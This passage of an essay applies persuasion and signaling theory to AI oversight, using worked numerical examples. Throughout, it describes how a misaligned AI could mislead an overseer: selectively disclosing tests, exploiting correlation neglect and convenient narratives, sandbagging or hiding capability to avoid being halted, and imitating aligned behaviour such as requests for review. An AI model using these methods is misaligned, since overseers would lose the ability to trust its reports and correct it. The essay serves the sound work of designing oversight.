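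The choice of what to disclose can matter more than the result itself. In another of their examples, the sender uses one of its three tests to learn the truth and the other two to produce results it can show. Each of those two gives the right answer only 42% of the time, but the sender shows a right answer whenever it has one, which happens two times in three. The receiver is therefore right to trust the result it sees, even though the test behind it is wrong more often than not.

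In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Yifan Dai, Drew Fudenberg and Harry Pei find limits to what a sender can achieve by searching. In their model, the sender commits to one public test and can then run more in secret. If the receiver knows the sender can run at most three more, the sender can prove it is hiding nothing by running three meaningless tests and showing all the results. Secrecy matters only if the receiver is unsure how many extra tests the sender can run and the sender could gain by revealing more.

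Suppose an overseer can refuse a plan, allow a limited trial or allow full deployment, and the AI values these at 0, 2 and 3. The overseer allows a trial if the probability that the plan is good is at least 1/3, and full deployment if it is at least 2/3. The public test has left that probability at 1/3. The AI would now like to run a conclusive test in secret and show the result only if the plan proves good, which would turn a trial into full deployment. But if the overseer thinks there is an even chance that the AI could have run a secret test, seeing no result lowers the probability that the plan is good to 1/5, and the overseer refuses the trial.

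This suspicion does not hurt the AI when the overseer can only approve or refuse. Approval is already the AI's best outcome, and a refused plan is certain to be bad, so further tests could not help the AI. Dai and colleagues confirm that the prosecutor can still win as many convictions as with full commitment.

The outcome can also depend on how the overseer treats missing evidence. An earlier version of *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* shows that when the number of secret tests has no upper limit, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, because the receiver assumes the worst about anything the sender leaves unproved. If the receiver is almost sure of the number of tests, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender does nearly as well as it would with commitment. An overseer who can make this scepticism credible therefore has a lot to gain,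 provided that conclusive tests exist.

The two papers once seemed to conflict because Arieli and Stewart let the receiver disbelieve conclusive proof that came unexpectedly, while Dai and colleagues did not. Arieli and Stewart's revised version extends their result to receivers who must accept such proof, under a condition that matches the one Dai and colleagues use when the sender cares only about the decision.

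### Facts the overseer cannot observe

A complete log of tests does not help if the AI reports on something the overseer cannot observe. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, the doctor knew that 40% of patients needed treatment, and the misaligned AI's false report was consistent with this, as a true report would have been. Aligned and misaligned AIs always pass this check, so passing it is no evidence about an AI's values.

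Fudenberg and Liang conclude that the doctor can control only how many patients the AI may influence. At what they call the *distrust point*, the AI has no information about individual patients and influences nobody. The doctor treats no one, and the payoff is 0 whatever the AI's aims. At the *trust point*, the doctor gives the AI the attribute that splits patients 40 to 60, as in the original example.

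As a middle option, the doctor can give the AI an attribute that picks out a small group, say 10% of patients. If the AI recommends treating that group, the payoff is 0.1 if all of them need it and −0.1 if none do. The AI cannot get the other 90% treated. Even if it claimed that every patient who needs treatment is among them, that would be only 44% of them, and the doctor treats a group only if at least half need it. This holds as long as the small group is less than 20% of patients. At 20%, the AI could claim that half of the remaining 80% need treatment, and the doctor would treat them all.

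| Patients the AI can influence | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (distrust) | 0 | 0 |
| A group of just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| All (trust) | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Fudenberg and Liang call the middle option the *hedge point* and show that the best trade-offs lie on straight lines from distrust to hedge and from hedge to trust. If the doctor weighs the best case by the probability λ that the AI is aligned, then for the figures in the table, the doctor should give the AI influence over no one when λ is below 1/2, over the small group when λ is between 1/2 and 2/3, and over everyone when λ is above 2/3.

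Full trust can require much more confidence than this. If 34% of patients needed treatment instead of 40%, the doctor would have to be 94% sure that the AI was aligned. If less than a third need treatment, the hedge point disappears, because the AI can no longer get the larger group treated. If 25% need treatment and the attribute picks out 1% of patients, the AI can cause at most that 1% to receive treatment they don't need.

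The payment engineer could use the same remedy by relying on the AI's word only for a small class of changes, such as those that affect a single report. Because a bad change does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the engineer should do this only if λ is above 0.75. The limit caps the damage but provides no evidence about the AI's values, so a good result in the small class is a poor reason to expand it.

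Fudenberg and Liang assume that a misaligned AI knows everything and wants the worst possible outcome, which is a harsher assumption than that it only wants approvals. They leave partly aligned AIs and repeated decisions to later work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers partial alignment and supports a similar policy. It proves that when an AI's values differ from the user's, handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Handing over particular kinds of problem can still be rational with moderate misalignment, if the AI is enough more accurate than the user or can do enough things the user can't.

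### Counting persuasive proposals

Some work, such as a proposal for keeping a future AI under control, is hard to check because nobody yet knows how to test it. Alignment researchers have debated online whether people could safely delegate such work to AI. One of them suggested that perhaps 2²⁰⁰ possible documents of a given length would look promising to a reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of these would be correct. An AI that chose at random among the promising documents would almost never pick a correct one.

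John Wentworth gave a more general version of the argument. Of all the ten-page documents that look good, the ones that are also good have to meet an additional, complicated requirement. Each such requirement exponentially reduces the number of documents that qualify, so only a tiny fraction of convincing proposals are good.

Christiano replied that this would apply just as well to people. Almost everything a person wrote to look like good alignment work would then be persuasive but wrong, and he thought that was only partly true. He suggested considering what would happen if we delegated the work to sociopathic humans. He wrote that fooling a reviewer is clearly easier than doing good work if the review is short, but he expected that to reverse quickly in long reviews with well-informed critics.

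Wentworth answered that human authors can examine how they arrived at a proposal, so they can trust the process as well as the result. An AI's real reasoning may be so unlike ours that it can fake a human-looking argument more easily than it can follow one. Christiano objected to any argument that implies skill at reviewing makes no difference until it is nearly perfect, and Wentworth agreed that this was the crux.

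The counting argument does imply this. Another participant guessed that the number of persuasive documents might fall from 2³⁰⁰ in a quick training review to 2¹⁵⁰ after an expert had studied for five years. With 2¹⁰⁰ correct documents, that still leaves 2⁵⁰ persuasive documents for every correct one. But no AI picks documents at random, so what matters is how easily it arrives at correct documents compared with persuasive ones.

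Suppose one attempt in a thousand produces good work, and the AI submits the first attempt that will pass review. If a quick review passes one bad attempt in 20, only 2% of approved proposals are good. If a long review passes one bad attempt in 100,000, 99% are good. Improving review therefore helps well before review is perfect, as Christiano held. But this assumes that the AI has no preference between good and bad proposals. An AI that wants a particular bad proposal approved will keep rewriting it, as in the table of k tries.

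As Wentworth argues, most human authors are trying to be right, which makes their proposals more likely to be correct even before anyone reviews them. An overseer who doesn't know an AI's aims cannot count on that. Learning to judge proposals may also take more effort than producing them. One participant estimated that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning how to recognise a good cipher.

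### When the AI shapes how the overseer reasons

In the models so far, the overseer draws the right conclusion from the evidence and what they know about the AI. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) drops this assumption. The receiver's belief is a distorted version of what Bayes' rule would give, and the sender knows the distortion. The string method still finds the sender's best policy if the graph accounts for the distortion.

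Faulty reasoning does not always help the AI. The AI cannot persuade an engineer who never changes their mind. An engineer who moves only three quarters of the way from the prior to the correct posterior reaches 0.75 only when the correct posterior is 0.87. The AI's best test then passes 6 bad changes per hundred proposals instead of 13, and the engineer gains about 22 instead of nothing.

Overreacting to evidence does much more harm. Suppose the AI runs one test and reports the result in five places, and the engineer treats the reports as five independent results. De Clippel and Zhang show that this mistake, known as *correlation neglect*, has the same effect as raising the likelihood ratio of the evidence to the fifth power. To get from 0.4 to 0.75, the engineer needs a ratio of 4.5, and the fifth root of 4.5 is only 1.35. The AI can therefore use a test that 74% of bad changes pass. The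 engineer approves 84 changes in a hundred and believes that each is 75% likely to be good, but only 47% of them are. If a good change counts as 1 and a bad one as −3, the loss is 93 per hundred changes.

For a Bayesian overseer, approval guaranteed that the plan was good with probability at least t, and approvals had a ceiling of p/t. Neither the guarantee nor the ceiling holds here. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, report a 2022 result by Levy and colleagues that a sender can exploit correlation neglect to produce any beliefs it wants in each state.

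The timing of evidence can also matter, even though a Bayesian would reach the same belief however the sender spread it out. For example, an engineer might move only halfway towards the correct posterior each time they see evidence. Conclusive proof that a change is good raises their belief from 0.4 to 0.7, so they refuse. If the AI presents the same proof again, their belief rises to 0.85 and they approve. Azrieli and Das prove that, with such a receiver, a sender who wants approval always gains by releasing information in stages. The receiver never rules anything out completely, so a judge who updates this way may still convict after seeing proof of innocence. But in their model, unlike that of Levy and colleagues, the sender's power is limited however long it keeps sending information.

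Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, shows that even an empty message can help a persuader. Suppose a judge partly neglects base rates and, at each update, replaces the odds of guilt with their square root before considering the evidence. If the judge starts with a prior of 0.3 and convicts at 0.5, a prosecutor can win convictions in 76% of cases with a single report, compared with 60% before a Bayesian judge. If the prosecutor first sends a message with no content, the judge's belief rises from 0.3 to about 0.4, and the next report can raise the conviction rate to 87%. An engineer with the same habit could come to favour a plan more after a series of progress updates that contain nothing new.

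An AI can also offer an interpretation of facts the overseer already has. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who considers every success rate equally likely beforehand, and assumes that the rate never changed, should give the next company a 57% chance of success. Even if that assumption is correct, a persuader can raise the estimate to 80% by saying that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count.

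The false story also fits the record better, giving the observed sequence a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% for the true one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt the best-fitting story they hear, so the investor adopts the false one. If the investor were willing to consider any story, the persuader could raise the estimate to 99%, even if someone else told the investor the truth.

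An AI could say the same about its own record. If its first two changes failed and the next three worked, it could tell the payment engineer that an update fixed the problem. The estimated chance that the next change works would rise from 57% to 80%, past the 75% threshold, without the AI hiding or forging anything.

More data does not necessarily protect the overseer. A persuader can always claim that the facts were certain to appear if the plan is good, and otherwise just unlikely enough for this story to fit them as well as the overseer's own explanation does. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, this works if the overseer is open to any story and their own explanation gave the facts a probability of at most p/t, which is 53% for the payment engineer. Almost any detailed log meets this condition, because its exact sequence of events was improbable under any honest explanation.

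This overseer is vulnerable because they judge stories only by how well they fit. An engineer who thought, before seeing the record, that there was a 10% chance the AI had changed at that exact point would raise it to only 36% afterward. Averaging the two accounts gives the next change a 65% chance, so the engineer refuses it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold with some averaging and scepticism, so this approach protects the overseer only if they give convenient stories a low enough prior.

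*The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2022) studies a decision-maker with a different safeguard, who accepts an interpretation only if it gets the overall frequency of each kind of news right. The doctor's check on the 40% figure was similar, and the false report passed it. In *Strategic Interpretations* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen), the sender influences how the receiver interprets its messages, and de Clippel and Zhang note that in some cases this lets the sender get the outcome it wants every time.

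Experiments are needed to determine how far real AI systems can influence people in these ways. If a misaligned AI could do so reliably, b would be close to 1. Since the likelihood ratio of approval cannot exceed 1/b, approval would then be almost no evidence that the AI is aligned. If an aligned AI refrained from such methods, approval would be evidence of misalignment, as it was when only misaligned AIs called every plan good.

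### When checking gets cheaper

Better tools for checking claims don't necessarily solve a capability gap. As the payment example showed, a second check doesn't help the engineer if the AI knows about it and loosens its own test to match. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, argue that easier checking can even make a sender's public statements less informative. In their model, the sender can withhold evidence but not forge it, and each member of a large audience can spend resources to learn the truth. They find that as checking gets easier, the sender does best to be vaguer, because bold claims attract scrutiny.

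The explanation does not fit the paper's own model well, because in that model people gain most from checking when the public message leaves them most uncertain. Vague statements should therefore attract more scrutiny than bold ones. Even if the result holds, it concerns only the public message, and people who check for themselves may still end up knowing more.

Lukyanov and Safaryan acknowledge that models with a single receiver can give the opposite result. In Matysková and Montes (2023), a sender may reveal more to give the receiver less reason to investigate. An engineer who reviews an AI's changes alone is closer to that case, and would benefit from an easy and credible way to investigate even if they seldom used it. Lukyanov and Safaryan's warning applies more to a safety report that a developer publishes for thousands of users. Those users should check whether the report still makes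 specific claims after fact-checking tools improve.

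## When the AI's values are what is hidden

Most of the calculations so far concern whether a plan is good. An overseer deciding how far to trust an AI in future also needs to know whether the AI is aligned. The same approval can raise the probability that the plan is good while lowering the probability that the AI is aligned.

### An approval that counts against the AI

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It uses the judge's numbers, so 30% of plans are good, and the overseer approves a plan if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The overseer also believes that 80% of AIs are aligned. Aligned AIs report truthfully on their plans, misaligned ones always claim success, and both kinds have equally good plans on average. A hundred proposals would turn out as follows.

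| | Approved and good | Approved and bad | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from aligned AIs | 24 | 0 | 56 |
| 20 from misaligned AIs | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| All 100 | 30 | 14 | 56 |

The overseer approves 44 plans, of which 30 are good, so a report of success raises the probability that the plan is good from 0.30 to 0.68, and approving is the right decision. But only 24 of the 44 plans come from aligned AIs, so the same approval lowers the probability that the AI is aligned from 0.80 to 0.55. The approval rates are a = 0.3 for aligned AIs and b = 1 for misaligned ones. A refusal raises the probability that the AI is aligned, because only an aligned AI admits that its plan is bad.

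The loss of trust affects the next decision. If the same AI reports success on a second, unrelated plan before anyone knows how the first turned out, the probability that the second plan is good rises only to 0.49. The overseer should refuse it, because the AI's chance of being aligned has fallen below 0.57, the judge's critical credibility. If the first plan has already worked, that chance returns to 0.80, its level before the approval, because 24 of the 30 good plans came from aligned AIs. If the first plan has failed, the AI is certainly misaligned.

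Failure is such strong evidence only because aligned AIs in the example never make mistakes. If they mistook one bad plan in ten for a good one, an approval would lower the probability of alignment to 0.60, and a later failure would lower it to 0.29.

Assuming that aligned and misaligned AIs have equally good plans makes little difference as long as the overseer relies on the AI's word. Even if 90% of aligned AIs' plans were good and only 10% of misaligned AIs' plans were, approval would lower the probability of alignment from 0.80 to 0.78. Approval cannot raise that probability, because a misaligned AI wins approval every time and an aligned AI cannot win it more often.

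The assumption matters more when the overseer can check plans. If 30% of plans from both aligned and misaligned AIs were good, approval after a check that catches every bad plan would leave the probability of alignment at 0.80, because both kinds of AI would be approved equally often. If 60% of aligned AIs' plans were good and 30% of misaligned AIs' plans were, approval after the same check would raise the probability to 0.89. The overseer therefore learns about an AI's values from checking plans only if misaligned AIs propose worse plans.

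An aligned AI that kept working until it had a good plan would also win approval every time, and approval would then be no evidence about the AI's values. Some misaligned AIs may prefer refusals. In Fudenberg and Liang's medical example, when fewer than a third of patients need treatment, an AI that wants the worst outcome can do best by calling a useful attribute uninformative, so that the doctor treats nobody. If half the misaligned AIs in the example above condemned every plan, a refusal would raise the probability of alignment only to 0.85.

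The misaligned AI could also hide its values better by admitting that 70% of its plans are bad, as an aligned AI does. Both would then win approval 30% of the time, and neither approvals nor refusals would reveal anything about their values. An AI that wants as many approvals as possible would lose most of them this way, but one that wants a single back door in the payment system could easily give up its other plans, because it still chooses which ones to recommend.

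### Signals that could separate the two

Aligned and misaligned AIs pool, meaning they send the same signal, unless the aligned one has a signal that the misaligned one would not find worth copying. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models senders who can use AI to produce evidence of their ability. In its model, a signal deters imitation only when the less able sender would lose at least as much by producing it as they would gain by passing for an able one.

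In the job market example, each unit of schooling cost a less able worker 2, and that worker could gain 10 by passing for an able one, so five units were just enough to deter imitation. Suppose an AI tutor lowers the less able worker's cost to 1.25 a unit but leaves the able worker's at 1. It now takes eight units to deter imitation, so standing out costs the able worker 8 instead of 5. If the tutor lowers the less able worker's cost to 1, no amount of schooling separates the two. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* shows how AI assistance can support pooling in this way, by changing the cost of imitation.

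People judge an engineer's care by signs such as full documentation, a long list of tests and a patient explanation, which used to take effort that a careless engineer would avoid. An AI can produce them with about the same effort whatever its values, so at most they distinguish capable AIs from less capable ones.

Giving up permissions could signal an AI's values. Suppose an AI can win approval by offering to give up its network access, and approval is worth 5 to either kind of AI. An aligned AI loses 1 because its work becomes slower, while a misaligned AI loses 10 because it planned to use the network to copy customer data. Only the aligned AI makes the offer, so the offer is strong evidence of alignment.

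The same offer would fail if the misaligned AI expected to get its access back in a month and so lost only 3. It would also fail if approval were worth 20 to the misaligned AI because it wanted the payment system most. In both cases, the misaligned AI would still lose more than the aligned one by making the offer. But the overseer needs it to lose more than approval is worth to it, and it wouldn't.

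*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models of costly signals between states that might go to war. In its model, a state about to gain a decisive advantage from AI wants to show a rival that it will not abuse that advantage. The paper considers four kinds of cost, each with a rough counterpart for an AI that wants to show it is aligned.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Possible counterpart for an AI |
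|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Spending much of its computing budget on extra tests |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Accepting shutdown if an audit finds a breach |
| Installments | Over time, whatever it does | Working under a slow monitor as long as it runs |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover part later | Building tools for open auditing that are useful only if it works openly |

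Sunk costs are the least useful of these to an overseer. Both aligned and misaligned AIs bear them, and a misaligned AI may accept them more readily if it wants approval more. Tied hands are more promising, because an AI that means to keep the rule expects no penalty. But this penalty, like the one for false reports, deters a misaligned AI only if audits catch enough breaches. A monitor takes some time from both kinds of AI, and is a greater burden on the misaligned one if it can no longer act unseen.

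Unlike a state, an AI seldom chooses its own terms. If a developer puts every AI under the same shutdown rule, the rule may deter misconduct, but an AI's acceptance of it signals nothing about its values. Later training may also change those values, so the system that has to keep a promise may differ from the one that made it.

A misaligned AI can easily imitate much of what makes an AI seem trustworthy, because it loses little by professing good values, admitting a minor fault or turning down a small opportunity to misbehave. Suppose that by misbehaving it would gain 1 outside a test, where nobody would catch it, and lose future approvals worth 9 in a test. It then does better to misbehave only when it thinks the probability of a test is below 10%. If the gain were 9, it would misbehave whenever it thought that probability was below 50%. Good behaviour is therefore better evidence of good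 values when the temptation is large and the AI has little reason to suspect a test.

### The choice of test as a signal

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor chooses the investigation before learning whether the defendant is guilty, so the choice itself reveals nothing about guilt. But if an AI already knows something about its own values, an overseer can learn from which test the AI asks for as well as from the result.

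*Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (Perez-Richet, 2014) models a sender who knows whether it is a high or a low type and chooses a test to try to win the receiver's validation. The receiver wants to validate only high types. If the high type is an aligned AI and the low type a misaligned one, the misaligned AI always wants to copy the aligned AI's choice of test, because choosing a different one would reveal its type. The analysis can therefore treat both as choosing the same test. If a test that reveals everything is available, an aligned AI is certain to win approval in every equilibrium, since it could otherwise switch to that test.

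No test fully reveals an AI's values, and the theory predicts much less without such a test. Almost any choice of test can then persist, because the overseer might take a request for a different test as a sign of misalignment. Perez-Richet considers many of these outcomes unreasonable. If aligned AIs would gain from switching to another test, the overseer should expect either aligned AIs alone or both kinds to switch. This reasoning leaves only the outcomes that are best for the aligned AI.

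Even these outcomes can be bad for the overseer, and a small change in the available tests can make a large difference. Suppose the overseer starts with a 0.8 probability that an AI is aligned and approves it unless a test lowers that probability to below 0.5. Test scores follow a bell curve, with a higher average for aligned AIs, and a test's strength is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. If the available strengths run from 1 to 2.6, an aligned AI is most likely to pass the weakest test, which rarely gives a score low enough to change the overseer's mind. An aligned AI passes that test 97.0% of the time, but a misaligned AI passes it 81% of the time.

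Now suppose someone develops a test with a strength of 3. An aligned AI passes this one 97.5% of the time, so it switches to the strongest test, and the misaligned AI has to do the same. The misaligned AI's approval rate drops from 81% to 15%, and the probability that an approved AI is aligned rises from 0.83 to 0.96. These figures illustrate a jump that Perez-Richet describes in general terms, and he notes that a rule requiring a higher minimum precision could have the same effect.

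Overseers can also make an aligned AI want a stricter test by offering more than a yes or a no. In *Informed Information Design*, Koessler and Skreta (2022) return to the prosecutor and suppose that he knows whether the defendant is guilty. In their example, the judge imposes 20 years in prison if guilt is at least one third likely, and 30 years if it is at least two thirds likely. The prosecutor values these sentences at 2 and 3.

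For an AI, the two sentences could be limited and full access. Suppose 20 of every 100 AIs are aligned. A lenient test can pass all 20 and half of the 80 misaligned ones, which is just enough for those that pass to earn limited access. A strict test that passes all 20 but only 10 of the 80 earns them full access. An AI that did not know its own type would prefer the lenient test, with an expected value of 1.2 against 0.9. But an AI that knows it is aligned gets 3 from the strict test and only 2 from the lenient one. Koessler and Skreta therefore rule out the lenient test when full access is possible. If limited access were the most an AI could get, they would not rule it out, because the aligned AI would have no reason to ask for a stricter test.

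An AI may also be unsure of its own values, for example because it cannot predict how it would act in new situations. *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender* (Hedlund, 2017) studies a sender who has imperfect private information and whose payoff increases with the receiver's belief. Hedlund finds that in the plausible equilibria, either the sender's choice of test reveals its private information or the test reveals the facts completely.

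For example, suppose a confident AI puts the probability that it is aligned at 0.7, a doubtful AI puts its own at 0.4, and each earns the square root of the overseer's probability that it is aligned. If the overseer knew which was which, neither would want an audit, and they would earn 0.84 and 0.63. If the overseer doesn't know, the doubtful AI would like to pass for the confident one. A full audit would lower the confident AI's average payoff by 0.14, from 0.84 to 0.70, but it would lower the doubtful AI's by 0.44 if it were posing as the confident one. Because the doubtful AI would lose more, the confident AI can separate itself by accepting a 47% chance of an audit. It then earns 0.77 on average, and the doubtful AI would gain nothing by copying it.

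An earlier version, *Bayesian signaling* (Hedlund 2014), notes that the receiver can be better off than if she had known the sender's type from the start, and might even refuse to listen if the sender offered to tell her. In the example, an overseer who already knew which AI was which would get no audit. *Signaling through Bayesian persuasion* (Hedlund 2024) extends the analysis to more than two states. It links separation to senders who would lose from full disclosure if they and the receiver shared a prior, as both AIs in the example would.

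These results depend on a test that can reveal everything and on an overseer who responds to small changes in belief. If the tests are imperfect and the overseer can only approve or reject, the AI's choice of test may reveal nothing about its values. An AI that volunteers for a demanding audit gives some evidence of alignment only if the audit would probably expose a misaligned AI.

### Ability as a clue to values

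Developers often use ability tests to decide how much freedom to give an AI. Bergemann and colleagues ask when such tests can also protect against misalignment. Their answer depends on the fact that an AI can hide ability but cannot fake it.

Their model is close to the budget example, in which the AI knows the right budget and wants to spend d more. Here the AI sets the budget itself, up to a limit that depends on its test score. If the overseer knew d, the best limit would be 1 − d. A limit L restricts the AI only when the right budget is above L − d, and the best L equals the average right budget in those cases. That average is halfway between L − d and 1, so it equals L only if L = 1 − d.

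Suppose there are two AIs, one strong and one of middling ability, and both could spend up to 0.8. If the strong AI has a bias of 0.2 and the middling one 0.3, the best limits are 0.8 for the strong AI and 0.7 for the middling one. The strong AI passes the test because failing would only lower its limit. The middling AI would prefer the higher limit but cannot pass. The overseer does as well as if they had known both AIs' abilities and biases, because only the less misaligned AI passes.

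If the biases are reversed, the best limits are 0.7 for the strong AI and 0.8 for the middling one. The strong AI now fails the test on purpose (*sandbagging*) and gets the looser limit. Testing is therefore useless, and the overseer can do no better than give both AIs the same limit, which is 0.745 if the two are equally common. When bias rises with ability and then falls again, the best policy treats AIs over a middle range of ability alike and gives the most capable ones more freedom, because they can prove their ability and therefore their better values.

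A pass in this model is only indirect evidence about values, because it depends on the overseer already knowing how bias changes with ability. Bergemann and colleagues assume this relationship is exact. An overseer who wrongly believed that stronger AIs were less biased would set limits of 0.8 and 0.7 and give the looser one to the more misaligned AI. Nobody yet knows whether bias rises or falls with ability in advanced AI, and the answer may differ between training methods.

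The argument also applies beyond formal tests. According to Bergemann and colleagues, an AI's reports include the proposals it submits for approval, its record from a trial period and its behaviour during training, and it can use any of these to seem more aligned or less able than it is. This can happen without the AI planning it. If developers retrain or withdraw systems whose misconduct they detect, the remaining systems will tend to be those that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

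When every AI is fully capable, an AI's ability is not evidence about its bias, so the overseer must rely on what they know about the training method. If they set one limit for all AIs, the best limit depends on the average of the squared bias, which equals the square of the average bias plus its variance. The best limit is 0.75 both for a method that always produces a bias of 0.25 and for one that produces an average bias of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A lower average bias can therefore offset greater uncertainty about the bias when the overseer sets the limit. Bergemann and colleagues find that the two improvements are still complements in value, meaning that reducing either the bias or the uncertainty is worth more when the other is already low.

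### When every capable AI hides

An AI that conceals its ability need not have bad intentions. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Let V be the value to a misaligned AI of being allowed to continue, and η the probability that an evaluation detects an attempt to hide. If hiding itself reduces the AI's payoff by less than (1 − η)V, every highly capable AI hides its ability, whatever its values. An aligned AI has at least as strong a reason to hide as a misaligned one, because it may also value the good it would do for people.

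For example, suppose that a capable AI brings people a gain of 2 if it is aligned and a loss of 8 if it is not, and that 30% of capable AIs are misaligned. People would lose 1 on average by letting a capable AI continue, so they halt any AI that shows high ability. If the AI gains 10 from continuing and evaluations detect 20% of attempts to hide ability, hiding is worthwhile as long as it reduces the AI's payoff by less than 8. If hiding reduces the payoff by only 1, deterring it would require evaluations that detect at least 90% of attempts.

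An evaluation that finds low ability is then no evidence either way about an AI's values, and neither is the discovery that an AI was hiding its ability. This result holds only if ability and alignment are independent, the AIs do not randomise, and capable AIs are rare enough that people keep using those that appear weak. In the example, if a weak AI brings a gain of 1, capable AIs are rare enough as long as they make up no more than 56% of all AIs.

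Mohseni advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on capability alone. If people halted only capable AIs that also showed signs of misalignment, an aligned AI would have less reason to hide its capabilities, and hiding them would start to be evidence of misalignment. But this policy requires separate evidence about the AI's values, which a test of ability does not provide.

### Requests for review

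An AI may also draw the overseer's attention to a plan by asking for a review. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, uses the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot can detect a broken shelf bracket, but its human operator cannot. A fast retrieval is worth 430 to her on average if the bracket is intact and −840 if it is broken, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is broken. Her expected gain from letting the robot go ahead is 49, and she would stop it only if she thought the chance of a broken bracket was above 34%.

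A request for review costs 100. If the operator treats requests as a formality, she will let the robot go ahead even after one. The robot expects this, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she learns from a request that the bracket is broken and stops the retrieval. The robot doesn't know how much this operator cares about safety, but asking is worthwhile if there is more than a 12% chance that she would want to stop. Tong sets that chance at one half, which makes the shared understanding worth 96 per proposal on average.

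An operator who ignores the first request may still learn from it and stop the next retrieval. Without requests, she has to learn from accidents. In the example, 90% of retrievals from a damaged shelf end with a dropped item or a fallen stack, and none from a sound shelf do.

In Tong's model, the robot and the operator have the same payoff, so the robot is aligned by assumption. A request for review is evidence about the plan, but whether it is also evidence about values depends on what a misaligned AI would do. Suppose 80% of AIs are aligned and ask for review when a plan is harmful, and only then. If 30% of their plans are harmful and misaligned AIs never ask, a request proves that the AI is aligned. Silence lowers the probability of alignment only from 0.80 to 0.74, because aligned AIs are also silent about most of their plans.

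A misaligned AI could easily imitate an aligned AI's requests for review by asking about 30% of its plans and choosing ones it doesn't care about. Its requests would then be no evidence about its values, and harmful plans could be among those it didn't flag. The overseer can look for them by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged plans. If the AI knew that one of these was harmful, its failure to flag it is strong evidence of misalignment, however many other plans it flagged.

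## When several AIs inform the same overseer

An overseer who doesn't have time to check a sample of plans could ask a second AI to look for what the first one left out. This works best when the second AI gains by revealing what it finds.

In the payment example, an AI that wants approvals lets through 13.3 bad changes per hundred, just few enough for the engineer to keep approving. Suppose a rival AI gains from every refusal. Both AIs can add any test they like, and the results are public. The rival can keep the engineer's confidence in most changes just below the threshold for approval, like the hostile colleague in the earlier example, so the engineer refuses nearly everything. The first AI then does better by revealing more. One of them always gains from further disclosure until the engineer knows exactly which changes are good. The engineer then approves only the 40 good changes in every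 hundred, and gains 40 instead of nothing.

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that when senders have exactly opposed interests, there is always an equilibrium in which they all reveal everything. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) finds that two senders are enough for full disclosure, even without open opposition, if they are unsure of each other's aims and each might share the receiver's.

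When a rival AI informs the same overseer, approval is strong evidence about the plan but no evidence about the AI's values. Aligned and misaligned AIs both win approval 40 times in a hundred, so the likelihood ratio is 1 unless misaligned AIs propose worse plans. Without a rival, approval counted slightly against an AI.

### When rivals reveal at least as much as colluders

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) compares senders who choose their tests separately with senders who collude to maximise their joint payoff. It proves that collusion can never be more informative than competition, whatever the senders want, if and only if a condition called *Blackwell-connectedness* holds. This condition requires that, whatever the others reveal, each sender can produce alone any more informative result that the whole group could produce. Under this condition, if collusion revealed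 more, at least one sender would prefer the collusive result and could produce it alone. Competition may still reveal different facts from collusion, and these may not be the ones a particular overseer needs.

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example of how competition can backfire, two firms each sell a drug that works well for 20% of consumers. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more than 50% likely to work well for them. Each firm can reveal how well its drug works for each consumer, or reveal nothing. If neither reveals anything, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both do, each sells to 34%. But a firm that reveals alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so neither reveals anything. If each firm could also test the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. An engineer choosing between two AIs' proposals should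 therefore let each AI test the other's proposal.

The theorem assumes that tests are free, that senders choose them simultaneously and that nobody can hide a result among many irrelevant ones. When senders act in turn, one may stay silent to avoid provoking disclosures from the next. Even so, Wu and Ye (2021), in a paper also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two rivals acting in turn in a laboratory experiment revealed more in total than a single sender did.

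### AIs with different biases

Collina and colleagues study AIs that partly share the user's aims. In their model, all the AIs have the same information about a case, and the user may have some of their own. Each developer fixes a rule for how its AI replies at every point in a conversation. The user knows these rules, talks to each AI privately for a set number of rounds, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses an action.

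Their main assumption is about the AIs as a group. If u is the user's payoff and U₁, U₂ and so on are the AIs' payoffs, there must be weights, none of them negative, and a constant c for which

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c

differs from u by at most ε, for every action and every state. In geometric terms, the user's payoff, up to a constant, lies near the *convex hull* of the AIs' payoffs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. No single AI has to be close to the user, and the user doesn't need to know the weights.

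In their example, a doctor consults AIs that want patients to do well but also favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose, for illustration, that drug A is right for 60 of every 100 patients and drug B for the other 40. Each AI gets a payoff of 1 when a patient receives the right drug, and a bonus of 2 when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

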